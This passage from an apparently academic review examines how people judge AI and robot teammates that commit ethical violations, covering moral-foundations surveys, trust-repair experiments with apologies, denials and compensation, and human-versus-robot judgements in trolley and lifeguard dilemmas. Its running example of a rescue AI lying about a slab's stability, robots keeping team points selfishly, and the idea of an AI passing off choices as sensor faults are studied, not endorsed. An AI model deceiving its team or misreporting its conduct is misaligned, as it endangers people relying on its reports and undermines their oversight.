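Choosing a label from a researcher's list is weak evidence that people see violations as different in kind. A participant can know that "betrayal" is the right word for booing one's own team without caring how betrayal differs from unfairness. Maninger and Shank cite an earlier survey that drew more directly on people's own experience. Participants chose one of the six foundations and described a time when an artificial agent had violated it, and each foundation was chosen by at least some of them.

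A rival view, which Maninger and Shank attribute to the psychologists Schein and Gray, is that harm is the most fundamental moral violation. A strong version of this view would be that betrayal and unfairness are just different sources of harm, and that people react only to how much harm they see. Researchers could test this by asking participants how much harm each scenario involves. If the type of violation still predicted participants' reactions among scenarios with equal perceived harm, the strong version would be wrong.

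Psychologists also distinguish moral transgressions from conventional ones. According to *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), which used scenarios of both kinds from earlier research, moral transgressions typically involve harm, and people judge them wrong everywhere, regardless of what authorities say. If the fire service allowed its AI to omit call signs on the radio, omitting them would no longer be wrong, but permission to lie about a slab would not make the lie acceptable. Asking people whether permission would make an AI's breach acceptable could show whether they see it as a moral matter or only as a breach of procedure. It would not separate a lie from a breach of privacy, because people would probably see both as moral matters.

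He, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics*, looked for differences that ratings might not show. Forty students at Shenzhen University read short scenarios in which an AI or a person committed a betrayal, a subversion or an odd but harmless act, such as wearing a heavy coat on a hot afternoon. Electrodes recorded the students' brain activity as they read, and the students rated each act from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral). For AI actors, betrayal scored 1.64, subversion 1.78 and the harmless acts 3.10.

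The difference between betrayal and subversion was clearer in the brain responses. The N1, an early signal that He and colleagues associate with automatic moral intuitions, was stronger for subversion. The P2, which they associate with closer processing of what has happened, was stronger for betrayal. If betrayal were simply a more serious version of subversion, one might expect both signals to be stronger for betrayal.

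This evidence is suggestive, but the betrayal and subversion scenarios also used different words, and brain responses to a phrase of two or three words may depend on its wording as well as its moral content. Linking each signal to a particular mental process is also an interpretation. The participants read about strangers, so it is unclear whether the differences would affect how anyone treats an AI teammate.

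### How severity and wording can pass for principle

The two studies of subversion disagree. The students in He and colleagues' study rated it almost as immoral as betrayal, whereas Maninger and Shank's participants often saw nothing wrong with it. The participants came from different populations and used different scales, but the scenarios may explain much of the disagreement. In Maninger and Shank's subversion scenarios, a robot turns away from its user, and a smart home system turns up the television while its user is talking about his military service. Their unfairness scenarios include an automated judge that takes on a criminal case even though the defendant's company programmed it. Participants may therefore have rated unfairness as more wrong than subversion because a biased trial is more serious than rudeness. An AI that told firefighters to ignore an evacuation order would also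 be subversive, and people would probably rate it much more harshly.

This problem, the severity confound, arises when the examples of one principle happen to be more serious than the examples of another. Suppose people judge by consequences alone, and rate anything that endangers a life 4 out of 5 for wrongness and anything that merely upsets someone 2. An experimenter who compares the lie about the slab with the leak of the woman's history will find that lying is rated two points worse than breaching privacy. If she instead compared a lie about a missing dog with a leak that revealed the woman's location to a violent ex-husband, she would find the reverse, even though the principle itself made no difference in either case.

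Severity may affect judgements of trust too. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a warm tone tended to make a chatbot seem more trustworthy when the stakes were low, but the pattern changed sharply when they were high. A researcher who compared minor lies with major privacy breaches could therefore attribute a difference in trust to the principle violated when the stakes had caused it.

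Scenarios can also differ in details unrelated to the principle or the severity of the breach. Banks acknowledges that the fairness dilemma was about people keeping their jobs and that the liberty dilemma used a relatively extreme example, human trafficking. Participants may have been reacting to unemployment or trafficking rather than to the principle. Maninger and Shank also acknowledge that their scenarios contain details that are not part of the moral foundation being tested.

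Their own results show how much such details can matter. The first study compared the new machine scenarios with Clifford and colleagues' original results for human offenders. Only 36% of people recognised betrayal by a machine, against 67% for the human originals, but the stories differed as well as the offenders. In one original, a Hollywood star agrees with a foreign dictator's denunciation of the United States, and in the machine version a university's talking robot does so. The second study gave the human offender nearly the same story as the machine, with a professor in place of the robot. Recognition of betrayal was then 44% for machines and 49% for humans, which was not a statistically significant difference. For subversion, a large gap remained with the matched stories, at 21% for machines and 56% for humans, so wording cannot explain all the differences between them.

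Textor and colleagues found that ethicality ratings depended on the type of violation, but they don't say in their abstract whether their scenarios were equally serious across the principles. Differences in severity could therefore at least partly explain the finding.

Researchers can reduce these problems by writing many scenarios for each principle, including minor and serious breaches of each. They can then test whether people still judge lies differently from privacy breaches when the consequences are equally bad. With only two or three scenarios per principle, one unusual scenario can change the average considerably. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because it only makes the results for those same scenarios more precise.

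### Responses other than trust

The type of violation might affect what people do about it as well as how much they trust the violator. Research on human wrongdoers suggests this. According to a chapter title in *Reacting to Wrongdoers* (Myers, 2022), harm leads to partner control (putting pressure on someone to behave better), and impurity leads to partner choice (finding someone else to deal with). With an AI teammate, people might demand a correction in the first case and a replacement in the second. A team could trust an AI equally little after either violation, but keep it after one and replace it after the other.

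The finding about impurity may not apply to machines. *The Relationship Between Face-Based First Impressions and Perceptions of Purity* notes that researchers define purity inconsistently and that violations of it include incest and cannibalism. Few machines could do anything comparable. A robot that left a battery on a corpse might disgust people, but they might also think that it couldn't have known better, or that it had disrespected the family.

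Among people's responses to violations by machines, blame has the most evidence. In Maninger and Shank's second study, greater wrongness led to greater blame, but this effect was weaker for machines than for humans in every moral foundation except harm. They conclude that when a machine directly harms someone, whatever usually shields it from blame no longer does. The effect was weaker for machines by an estimated 0.13 for harm (not significant) and 0.38 for subversion (significant), but they don't report a test of the difference between these figures. Harm may therefore stand out less than it appears to, just as finding no effect of violation type on trust doesn't prove that all types damage trust equally.

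### Where the classifications agree

Maninger and Shank's results and Banks's agree most closely about harm and unfairness. Participants usually recognised both, and few of Maninger and Shank's participants thought that a machine had done nothing wrong in those scenarios. Among the principles from medicine, harm corresponds closely to non-maleficence, and unfairness to justice. Participants in both sets of experiments found violations of loyalty harder to recognise. The results conflict about authority, for the reasons already given.

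The six moral foundations match the principles for AI teammates less well outside harm and fairness. Subversion overlaps with breaches of human control, and oppression with breaches of autonomy, but privacy and honesty have no foundation of their own. Participants who read that an AI lied about a slab would have to call this harm, cheating or betrayal, and they could choose differently without being confused about lying. Distinction, proportionality and necessity would probably all count as harm, although the ethics of war treats them as separate requirements. An experiment that sorts violations by moral foundation therefore can't show whether people tell a disproportionate attack from an attack on the wrong target.

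*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Clifford and colleagues' scenarios to study language models' own moral judgements. The wrongdoers in those scenarios are human, so the results do not show which violations people would tell apart if a language model committed them.

Most of the machines in Maninger and Shank's scenarios are not AI teammates. A weight-loss kiosk or a voting booth, for example, has no colleagues to betray or superior to disobey. One of the two, with colleagues, found that students who cared more about loyalty in daily life judged an AI's betrayals more harshly, but that their views about authority did not predict how they judged its subversions. They suggest that most people are unfamiliar with AI in the lower ranks of a hierarchy, such as an army. An AI teammate has a role, colleagues who depend on it and usually a human in charge,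 so people might recognise its betrayals and subversions more easily. An experimenter could test this by comparing how people judge the same disobedient act by a household robot and by an AI in a fire crew.

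## How an ethical violation affects trust, and whether trust can be repaired

When an AI lies about a slab, the captain has reason to lower her moral trust in it but not her performance trust. Experiments on ethical violations therefore need to measure moral trust and performance trust separately.

### Measuring two kinds of trust

Several experiments with robots use the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) used a version in which people rate how well each of 20 descriptions fits a robot, from 1 to 7. Eight descriptions measure performance trust, under the headings "reliable" and "competent", and the other twelve measure moral trust, under "ethical", "transparent" and "benevolent". People can also answer "does not fit", which matters because some may think no machine can be kind.

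The two kinds of trust can change independently because people draw different conclusions from failures of skill and failures of honesty. Nagy explains that people expect even capable people to make mistakes, so a single failure is weak evidence of low ability. They also think that an honest person won't deceive in any situation, while a dishonest person will lie or tell the truth depending on which benefits them. A single lie is therefore much stronger evidence about someone's honesty than a single honest statement. If people reason the same way about machines, moral trust in them should fall quickly and recover slowly.

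That reasoning comes from research on how people judge each other, and it may not fully apply to machines. Software that misjudges one slab will probably misjudge similar slabs, so after one error people could reasonably lose more performance trust in a machine than in a firefighter.

### A game in which a robot errs or helps itself

To test whether a moral violation damages trust more than a mistake, experimenters need a violation and a mistake that do equal harm. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes an online search game in which both reduce the team's score by the same amount. A player and a robot search a grid for ten rounds. Collecting a gold star adds 100 points to the team's score, and collecting a red circle subtracts 100. Collecting a pink triangle also subtracts 100 from the team's score,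 but it adds 100 to the collector's own score.

The team loses the same amount whether the robot picks up red circles, which means it is bad at the task, or pink triangles, which enrich the robot at the team's expense. If trust falls further after the triangles, the size of the loss can't be the reason. Players can't see what the robot is doing, and after each round they have to accept or discard its score before learning what it collected. Their choices measure reliance in every round, and a questionnaire measures trust at the end.

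About 100 people played the online game. Trivedi and colleagues report only a preliminary result, that the moral violation significantly affected trust. They also designed a more realistic version set in a three-dimensional office, with a fire extinguisher in place of the star, a fire in place of the circle and a "life potion" in place of the triangle. They did this partly because players of the original had to memorise what each shape meant. A player who forgot what a pink triangle meant could easily have mistaken a selfish act for another error.

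A later search game by Robinette and co-workers, which Nagy describes and partly repeated, gave fuller results. In this version, the robot either contributes nothing to the team or keeps its points for itself. Robinette's group found that failing at the task damaged performance trust more, while keeping the points damaged moral trust and overall trust more.

In Nagy's replication, 51 adults in the United States played seven rounds with Pepper, a humanoid robot shown on screen. Pepper cooperated for three rounds, then let the team down in the last four without comment. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

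| Measure | Robot contributed zero points | Robot kept its points | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 | No |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 | Yes |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 | Yes |
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | No |
| Honesty, asked after the last round | 5.14 | 2.54 | Yes |
| Performance, asked after the last round | 3.91 | 3.88 | No |

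The two robots' overall scores are almost equal, but people rated the selfish robot as less ethical. They also rated it as more competent, presumably because it had clearly found some points to keep.

The two kinds of trust overlap somewhat, however. The "Reliable" subscale belongs to performance trust, yet the selfish robot scored slightly lower on it. Robinette's group saw the same reversal and suspected that moral trust influences this subscale. That seems likely, since its items include "dependable", and one can't depend on a partner who keeps the winnings. The simple question about performance is also ambiguous, because a robot that finds coins and keeps them searches well but does nothing for the team.

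Nagy did not reproduce the finding that selfishness is worse for trust overall. But with groups of 23 and 28, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Players also chose in each round whether to put their own points into the team's score or keep them. In the last round, 61% of those with the selfish robot (17 of 28) kept their points, against 22% of those with the incompetent one (5 of 23). Nagy reports no significant difference, but the test compared the percentages from all seven rounds, and in four of those the players had not yet seen any violation when they chose. Comparing the last round alone gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, which suggests that the robot's behavior did affect whether players cooperated. Their reasons may have been practical rather than moral, because the team succeeds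 only if both partners contribute, so a player who expects the robot to keep its points has good reason to do the same.

### Three missions with an unethical teammate

In *Towards Ethical AI* (2024, first published online in 2022), Schelble, Lopez and colleagues studied 40 teams, each with two people and a simulated autonomous teammate. Every team completed three missions in a computer simulation. In each mission, the teammate did something ethical or unethical, and then either apologised or denied wrongdoing.

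Teams with the unethical agent trusted it significantly less, and had less trust in the team as a whole. They also saw the agent as substantially less ethical. Neither the apology nor the denial effectively restored trust. The agent's conduct had no detectable relation to the team's score, but teams with the unethical agent finished faster.

The times may be shorter because unethical options are often quicker, as skipping a safety check would be. People may also have talked less with an agent they disliked, in which case teamwork would have suffered without yet hurting the team's results.

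Finding no effect on score is weak evidence that misconduct doesn't harm a team's work. If half of the 40 teams had the unethical agent, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. A score also includes only what the experimenters decide to count. For example, if a rescue drill gave points for survivors brought out, an AI that lied about whether a slab was stable would not lower its team's score until the slab fell.

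There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding that apologies and denials didn't repair trust. First, the agent apologized for or denied every violation, so the experiment had no group in which an unethical agent stayed silent. The apologies may have slowed the loss of trust without reversing it. Second, the agent committed another violation in the next mission. An apology usually implies that the offence won't recur, so the second violation undermined the first apology, and by the third mission the team had little reason to believe anything the agent said about itself.

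Ordinary mistakes have a similar effect when they recur. In an experiment summarised by the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot. So the trust problems in Schelble's teams may have come as much from the repetition as from the ethical nature of the violations. An experiment could separate these effects by varying both the number of violations (one or three) and their type (a moral breach or an ordinary mistake).

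### Did trust recover by the third mission?

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper from the same research group, appears to give a more hopeful answer. It also studied teams of two people and one AI, which a researcher played. The AI again did something ethical or unethical in each of three missions. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust in the AI returned to its first-mission level by the third mission.

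However, the researchers measured trust after each mission, and the unethical AI committed its first violation during the first one. Suppose, with invented scores out of seven, that trust in an ethical AI is 5.5 after every mission, while trust in an unethical one is 3.5, then 2.8, then 3.5 again. Trust in the unethical AI has recovered to its first-mission level but is still two points below trust in the ethical one. This would fit both papers. People may lose more trust after a second violation and later regain that part of it, but never trust the AI as much as they would have trusted one that behaved well.

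The two papers also measure trust differently. The conference paper divides it into monitoring, confidence and fear, while the other paper measures trust in the agent, in the human teammate and in the team. Those first three could change for reasons unrelated to forgiveness. For example, a person who finds an AI's misconduct alarming in the first mission may be used to it by the third, and so be less afraid without thinking any better of the AI.

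The two papers may describe the same sessions. They have three authors in common and use the same team structure, number of missions and contrast between ethical and unethical acts. If they share data, neither replicates the other. Their results don't contradict each other even if the data are separate.

Schelble and colleagues also found that the AI's conduct was mostly unrelated to trust in the human teammate, apart from feelings of fear, paranoia and scepticism. Trust in either teammate also did not predict how well individuals performed. The researchers note that both findings differ from earlier work on teams with an incompetent AI. One possible explanation is that an incompetent AI gives its teammates bad work to build on, whereas an unethical one may still do its share of the task well.

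### Trusting an agent with the work

Participants' comments in focus groups support this explanation. In their second study, Textor and colleagues interviewed people who had just completed a team task with a simulated AI. The AI had committed ethical violations and then apologised for them or denied them. Participants thought worse of it and trusted it less, and its apologies and denials did not repair the damage. But they still felt they could trust it to perform tasks.

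With this attitude, the captain might let the AI keep mapping the building but refuse to let it advise on how much danger her crew should face. That would be reasonable if she thought the AI was good at mapping and bad at weighing lives. It would be less reasonable if the AI had lied, because it could also lie about the map, and she has no independent way to check it.

Focus groups show how people explain their attitudes, but members can sway one another, and people may describe a clearer distinction than they felt during the task. Participants may also have kept trusting the agent with tasks because the simulation gave them no one else to do the work. All seven researchers behind the 40-team experiment are also among the nine on Textor's paper, so the focus groups may not be independent evidence.

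### Why a machine's apology or denial may fail

Nagy quotes a list, from research on people, of six components of a full apology: expressing regret, giving an explanation, accepting responsibility, promising not to do it again, offering to repair the damage and asking for forgiveness. An AI teammate can say all six, but several depend on qualities that listeners may doubt a machine has.

A person's apology is informative because remorse is unpleasant and tends to change what people do. A firefighter who thinks the AI has no feelings won't learn anything from its apology. If she thinks its maker is responsible, an AI that accepts responsibility will seem to be covering for the company. Whether the AI can keep a promise not to lie again depends on whether anyone has changed its software, which the AI may not know. But an offer to repair the damage can be useful even if the AI has no feelings.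 For example, if it sends a drone to re-measure every slab it reported on, the crew is safer.

If the team saw what happened, or can look it up in a log, a denial is another lie. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) tested denials in an experiment with 82 people. According to Nagy, the robot promised not to use a special power against its partner, then used it. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot's act appeared to be a breach of integrity and the robot then denied it. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study, denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had failed at the task or breached integrity. A master's thesis with almost the same title describes the robot as a Pepper that either played games badly or cheated. People disposed to trust were more receptive to apologies, so an average result may hide that apologies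 worked for some people.

Denial has worked in some experiments. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, note that some studies found denials more effective after breaches of integrity and apologies more effective after failures of ability, while others found the opposite. A denial can presumably help when it might be true. An AI wrongly accused of hiding a sensor reading ought to deny it.

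Harris (2023), in *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, examined whether people infer from an AI's response that its behaviour is stable (it comes from something lasting) and controllable (the AI could have acted otherwise). In a vignette study with online workers, participants saw the behaviour as more stable when the AI denied wrongdoing than when it apologised. This suggests that denial could damage trust by leading the crew to see lying about slabs as the way the AI normally behaves, and so to expect more lies.

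But the other results do not support this mechanism. Apology and denial did not differ in how controllable they made the behaviour seem, and most of the links Harris predicted between these inferences and the expectation that the AI would change did not appear. A second study, with live teams and a simulated agent, had too few participants to be conclusive.

All of these reasons could also apply to people, since colleagues who repeat an offence after apologising, or deny what everyone saw, lose others' trust. To show that an apology fails *because* it comes from a machine, an experiment would need to compare it with the same apology from a human teammate who committed the same violation.

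### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

Kox and colleagues compared explanations from human and robot partners. In their study, 44 students went on simulated military missions with a partner who led the way and warned of explosives. Half had a human partner, and half had a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Partway through each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead.

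The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points. Ability corresponds roughly to performance trust, and benevolence and integrity to moral trust.

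| Rating and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner admitted an error, ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, and ratings of its ability partly recovered. When the partner explained its choice instead, ability ratings recovered a little, integrity ratings didn't change, and benevolence ratings fell further. The difference between these patterns was large (eta squared = 0.17) and similar for human and robot partners. The researchers caution that a real robot might have produced a different result, because both partners were virtual characters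 and the students could hardly interact with them.

Kox and colleagues describe this as a difference in how well trust can be repaired, but it could equally be a difference in when the violation became known.

Until the partner spoke, the students didn't know whether the explosion was a mistake or a risk that the partner had taken on their behalf, and their ratings at that point were almost identical. They learned that the partner had put speed ahead of their safety only when it explained the choice. A test of repair after a choice would need the partner to say or do something more once the students knew this. The experiment also lacked a group that received no explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion.

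The choice is useful for studying AI teammates because it involves no malice. Kox and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for often using robots that were greedy or broke promises, since real robots have no such motives. A rescue AI could have good reasons for sending a crew along the fastest route, under a slab that might fall, but the crew may still object that they weren't consulted.

It was unclear whether moral disapproval made the students less willing to work with the partner again. They liked the partner significantly less when its action was explained as a choice than when it was explained as an error, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly. For the robot, average willingness was 2.5 after a choice and 3.2 after an error, so a larger sample might well have found a difference.

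Some students separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." This may be why admitting a weak sensor did so little to lower the students' opinion of the robot's ability, since they could blame the sensor without thinking less of whatever made the decisions. If an error reduces moral trust in an AI less than a choice does, designers may be tempted to make an AI seem more trustworthy by having it lie and pass off its choices as sensor faults. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) found that honest explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied.

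### Compensation

Nagy's main experiment tested whether a robot can repair trust by making amends. It used the same coin game, with 217 people after exclusions. After each violation, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), which seems to be the published version of this experiment, concludes that compensation was the most effective strategy, increasing trust and willingness to collaborate again and reducing discomfort.

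The averages in Nagy's thesis suggest a narrower conclusion. These are the scores for moral trust, from 1 to 7.

| Robot's response | After contributing zero points | After keeping its points |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 4.68 | 2.46 |
| Explanation | 3.83 | 2.80 |
| Apology | 3.76 | 1.90 |
| Denial | 3.75 | 2.45 |
| Silence | 3.86 | 3.09 |

Compensation did best when the robot had merely performed badly. When the robot had kept points for itself, every response scored lower than silence, and the apology scored lowest. Each group had only 14 to 28 people, and none of the differences in moral trust between individual strategies was significant, so the data don't show that apologising for selfishness backfires. But they also give no sign that compensation restored moral trust after a moral violation, which is the kind of repair an unethical AI teammate would need.

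Compensation most clearly benefited performance trust, which averaged 4.15 across both kinds of violation when the robot offered compensation, 3.34 when it apologized and 3.26 when it gave an explanation. But for the selfish robot, performance trust was almost the same with compensation (4.27) as with silence (4.16). The kind of violation had a large effect on moral trust (partial eta squared = 0.24), far larger than the effect of the robot's response (0.04).

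The wording of the robot's messages may have contributed to the poor results. In the compensation message, the selfish robot offered to make up for its "bad performance" by giving the player some of its points. But it had searched well, and its offence was keeping the points for itself. The offered points also went to the player's individual score, so the team got nothing back. One of the explanations blamed a faulty sensor, which is hard to believe when the robot had found the coins and kept them. A robot that said "I kept points that belonged to the team, and here they are" might have done better.

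### Changed behaviour

Like Schelble's agent, Nagy's robot kept committing violations after it had tried to make amends, so neither experiment can show how people respond to an AI that commits one violation, admits it and then behaves well. People usually earn back trust this way, although the asymmetry between honest and dishonest acts suggests that it would be slow. A crew that had caught its AI in a lie would have to wonder whether the AI's later reports were honest only because lying had no advantage.

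When an AI teammate commits an ethical violation, its makers can find the fault, change the software and test the new version before it returns to the crew, which no one can do with a human teammate. An experiment could expose every team to the same lie and the same apology, then tell some teams that engineers had corrected the cause and show them the test results. Other teams would see only that the agent had stopped lying, and the rest would hear nothing further. If moral trust recovered mainly in the teams that saw the test results, people would be treating the violation as a defect. If it did not recover even in those teams, people might still blame the agent or the company that built it.

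Such an experiment should also include an agent whose fault nobody has fixed. Kox and colleagues argue that the aim should be calibrated trust, which matches what an agent deserves, rather than the highest possible trust. An AI that lied about a slab and still runs the same software deserves little trust when it describes the next one. If an apology alone restored the captain's confidence in it, this successful repair would put her crew in more danger than before.

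## Whether people hold AI agents and humans to the same norms

Suppose the AI at the collapsed building and an experienced firefighter both recommend saving the one person in the stairwell and leaving the four in the basement. The captain might judge the AI and the firefighter differently for the same advice. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* notes that some studies find people more critical of AI than of humans, while others find people more lenient toward AI.

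Part of the conflict arises because studies often merge four questions: whether an act is permitted, how wrong it is, how much blame the agent deserves, and whether that agent should be making the decision at all. The captain could think that anyone may choose the stairwell, and that lying about a slab is as wrong for a machine as for a firefighter. She could also think, without contradicting herself, that the firefighter deserves more blame for the lie, because he knows what a falling slab does to people, and that no machine should decide who waits for rescue. A researcher who asked her only about blame would conclude that she is lenient towards machines, while one who asked only whether a machine should decide would conclude that she is harsh.

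### Sacrificing one person to save several

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues published the first direct comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots, based on two online experiments with 316 people. According to Scheutz and Malle, the group designed a new version of the trolley problem to compare how people see a human's and a robot's actions in the same dilemma. In the trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Psychologists call diverting it the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives.

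In *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), participants thought more strongly that the robot should sacrifice one person to save many than that the human should, though they generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human as well. They thought the robot acted more wrongly if it did nothing, and the human acted more wrongly if he made the sacrifice.

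People blamed the human more for the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot about equally for either. They also blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. The popular summary that people want utilitarian robots therefore fits the ratings of wrongness better than the ratings of blame.

Later experiments only partly reproduced this difference between robots and humans. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Komatsu and co-workers in which both Japanese and American participants judged a robot more negatively than a human for inaction. In 2016, Malle's group varied the robot's appearance and found the difference only for a mechanical-looking robot. Participants tended to blame a humanoid robot, like a human, more for the sacrifice than for inaction.

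People can also apply the same norm to a human and a machine but blame them differently. In *AI in the Sky*, a 2019 study by Malle and colleagues, a human drone pilot or an artificial agent had to decide whether to launch a missile strike that could kill a bystander. Among participants willing to judge machines morally, more than 80% said the agent should launch, whether human or AI. But Sundvall and colleagues report that participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike against orders than for carrying it out, while they blamed the AI equally for both.

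### Whether a machine should decide at all

Someone can think a robot should divert the trolley and still not want a robot to make that decision. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of this aversion, mostly with online participants in the United States and Canada. They call their main measure "permissibility", but it concerns the decision-maker rather than the act. Participants rated whether it was appropriate for the human or machine to make such decisions, whether that agent should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so.

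The table gives average scores from five of the studies, on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher score means more willingness to let that agent decide.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky spinal surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
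| Risky spinal surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | The strike kills four children instead | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants in the first two studies may have expected machines to make worse decisions. The surgery and missile stories partly address this, because the human and the machine make the same decision with the same result. Participants still preferred the human. A computer whose decision led to a child's recovery scored slightly lower than a doctor whose patient died, although those scores come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions.

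The stories with bad outcomes said that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the computer had none, which could have biased the results. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the missile study without those sentences. The scores were 2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for the computer, so the gap hardly changed.

An AI teammate usually advises rather than decides, and people seem to object less to that. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer. The study is small, and the researchers treat it as relatively inconclusive. It also assumes that the doctor really decides, and some people who accepted a computer adviser might object if the doctor merely approved its advice.

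### A drowning fisherman and two drunk motorboaters

The trolley problem is a poor test of whether people want utilitarian machines, because only the utilitarian choice requires the agent to act. People may dislike a robot that does nothing simply because they wonder why anyone gave it the job. Sundvall and colleagues, from Michael Laakasuo's research group, wrote a story in which the agent has to act either way. They ran eight experiments with a total of 3,752 people, plus a web survey.

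In the story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart. A lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to save the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not both. Saving the motorboaters is the utilitarian choice, but they caused the accident. The researchers call a preference for saving the innocent "folk justice", whether people want to protect the innocent or to see the guilty get what they deserve.

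In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults each read one version and rated the decision on a seven-point scale of moral approval. They approved of the robot's decision about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not significant. Again, participants held the robot more strictly to a norm, but this time the norm required saving fewer people.

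Finland's public broadcaster then put the robot story online, and about 19,000 people answered. Respondents also rated a version in which a motor fault caused the crash, so nobody was to blame. These are the average acceptability scores, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| What the robot does | The motorboaters were drunk | Nobody was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the fisherman | 6.32 | 4.93 |
| Saves the two motorboaters | 2.94 | 5.10 |

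When nobody was at fault, saving two people scored only 0.17 points higher than saving one. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many answers, but the preference for saving more people is very weak. Visitors chose whether to take part, and they always saw the drunk version first, which may have affected how they rated the other version. They also never rated a human lifeguard, so the survey can't show whether people hold robots and humans to different standards.

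### Separating guilt from numbers

In the original story, the guilty party is also the larger one. To separate guilt from group size, the researchers ran an experiment with 912 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, in which either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk. Participants found it about 2.3 points less acceptable to save the guilty than the innocent, averaged over human and robot lifeguards. When the lifeguard saved a guilty fisherman and let two innocent people drown, the worse choice on both guilt and numbers, participants rated the robot about 0.7 points lower than the human.

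The original finding did not replicate in this larger sample. Participants judged robot and human lifeguards almost identically when they saved two drunk motorboaters and left the innocent fisherman. In a Czech version with 811 people, participants rated the robot's choice in that case as less acceptable than the human's, but only by 0.4 points. In an earlier experiment with 446 people and just one motorboater, participants very strongly preferred saving the fisherman, and there was no detectable difference between robots and humans.

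In the last experiment, 915 people read that either both parties were drunk or neither was. When the parties were equally to blame, participants preferred the lifeguard to save two people rather than one. They rated a robot that saved only one person about half a point lower than a human who did so, but rated robots and humans about equally when they saved two.

When Sundvall and colleagues pooled their experiments, robots received slightly less approval than humans, by 0.17 standard deviations. The gap was 0.29 when the agent saved the guilty and a statistically insignificant 0.06 when it saved the innocent. The researchers conclude that people judge a robot's good decisions much like a human's, but its bad decisions more severely.

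The pooled results are less clear about whether people want robots, more than humans, to save the greater number. The gap between robots and humans was larger when the agent saved one person (0.24) than when it saved two (0.12), which suggests that people do want this more from robots. But an analysis that separated the effects of numbers and guilt found no significant difference between robots and humans in how much numbers mattered.

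These experiments limit what anyone can conclude from the trolley studies. People want a machine to save more lives when other things are equal, but they want the same from a human lifeguard. Many would also rather the machine saved one innocent person than two people who caused the accident. But neither the human nor the machine lifeguard has to kill anyone, so the experiments do not show that Malle's participants would give up their preference for sacrificing one person to save others. As Sundvall and colleagues acknowledge, saving two people instead of one is also a weaker reason to set aside another principle than saving five instead of one.

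If the four people in the basement had caused the collapse by tampering with a gas pipe, many people would approve of the AI sending the crew to the innocent man in the stairwell, judging by the boating story. That doesn't mean an AI should rank survivors by guilt, because the lifeguard studies measure approval, and people can approve of an unfair choice. The AI would also have only minutes to work out who was responsible, using microphones and heat cameras, and it could not undo a mistake. Even if it knew for certain, one could argue that a rescue service owes help to everyone who is trapped, including those who caused the collapse.

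### Predicting a utilitarian machine without trusting it

Malle and colleagues asked what a robot ought to do, whereas Myers and Everett (2025) studied what people predict an AI will do and whether they trust it. Their paper, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, reports four preregistered studies, with 2,604 people in total, that compared human advisers with artificial moral advisers, which are AI systems that help people make ethical decisions.

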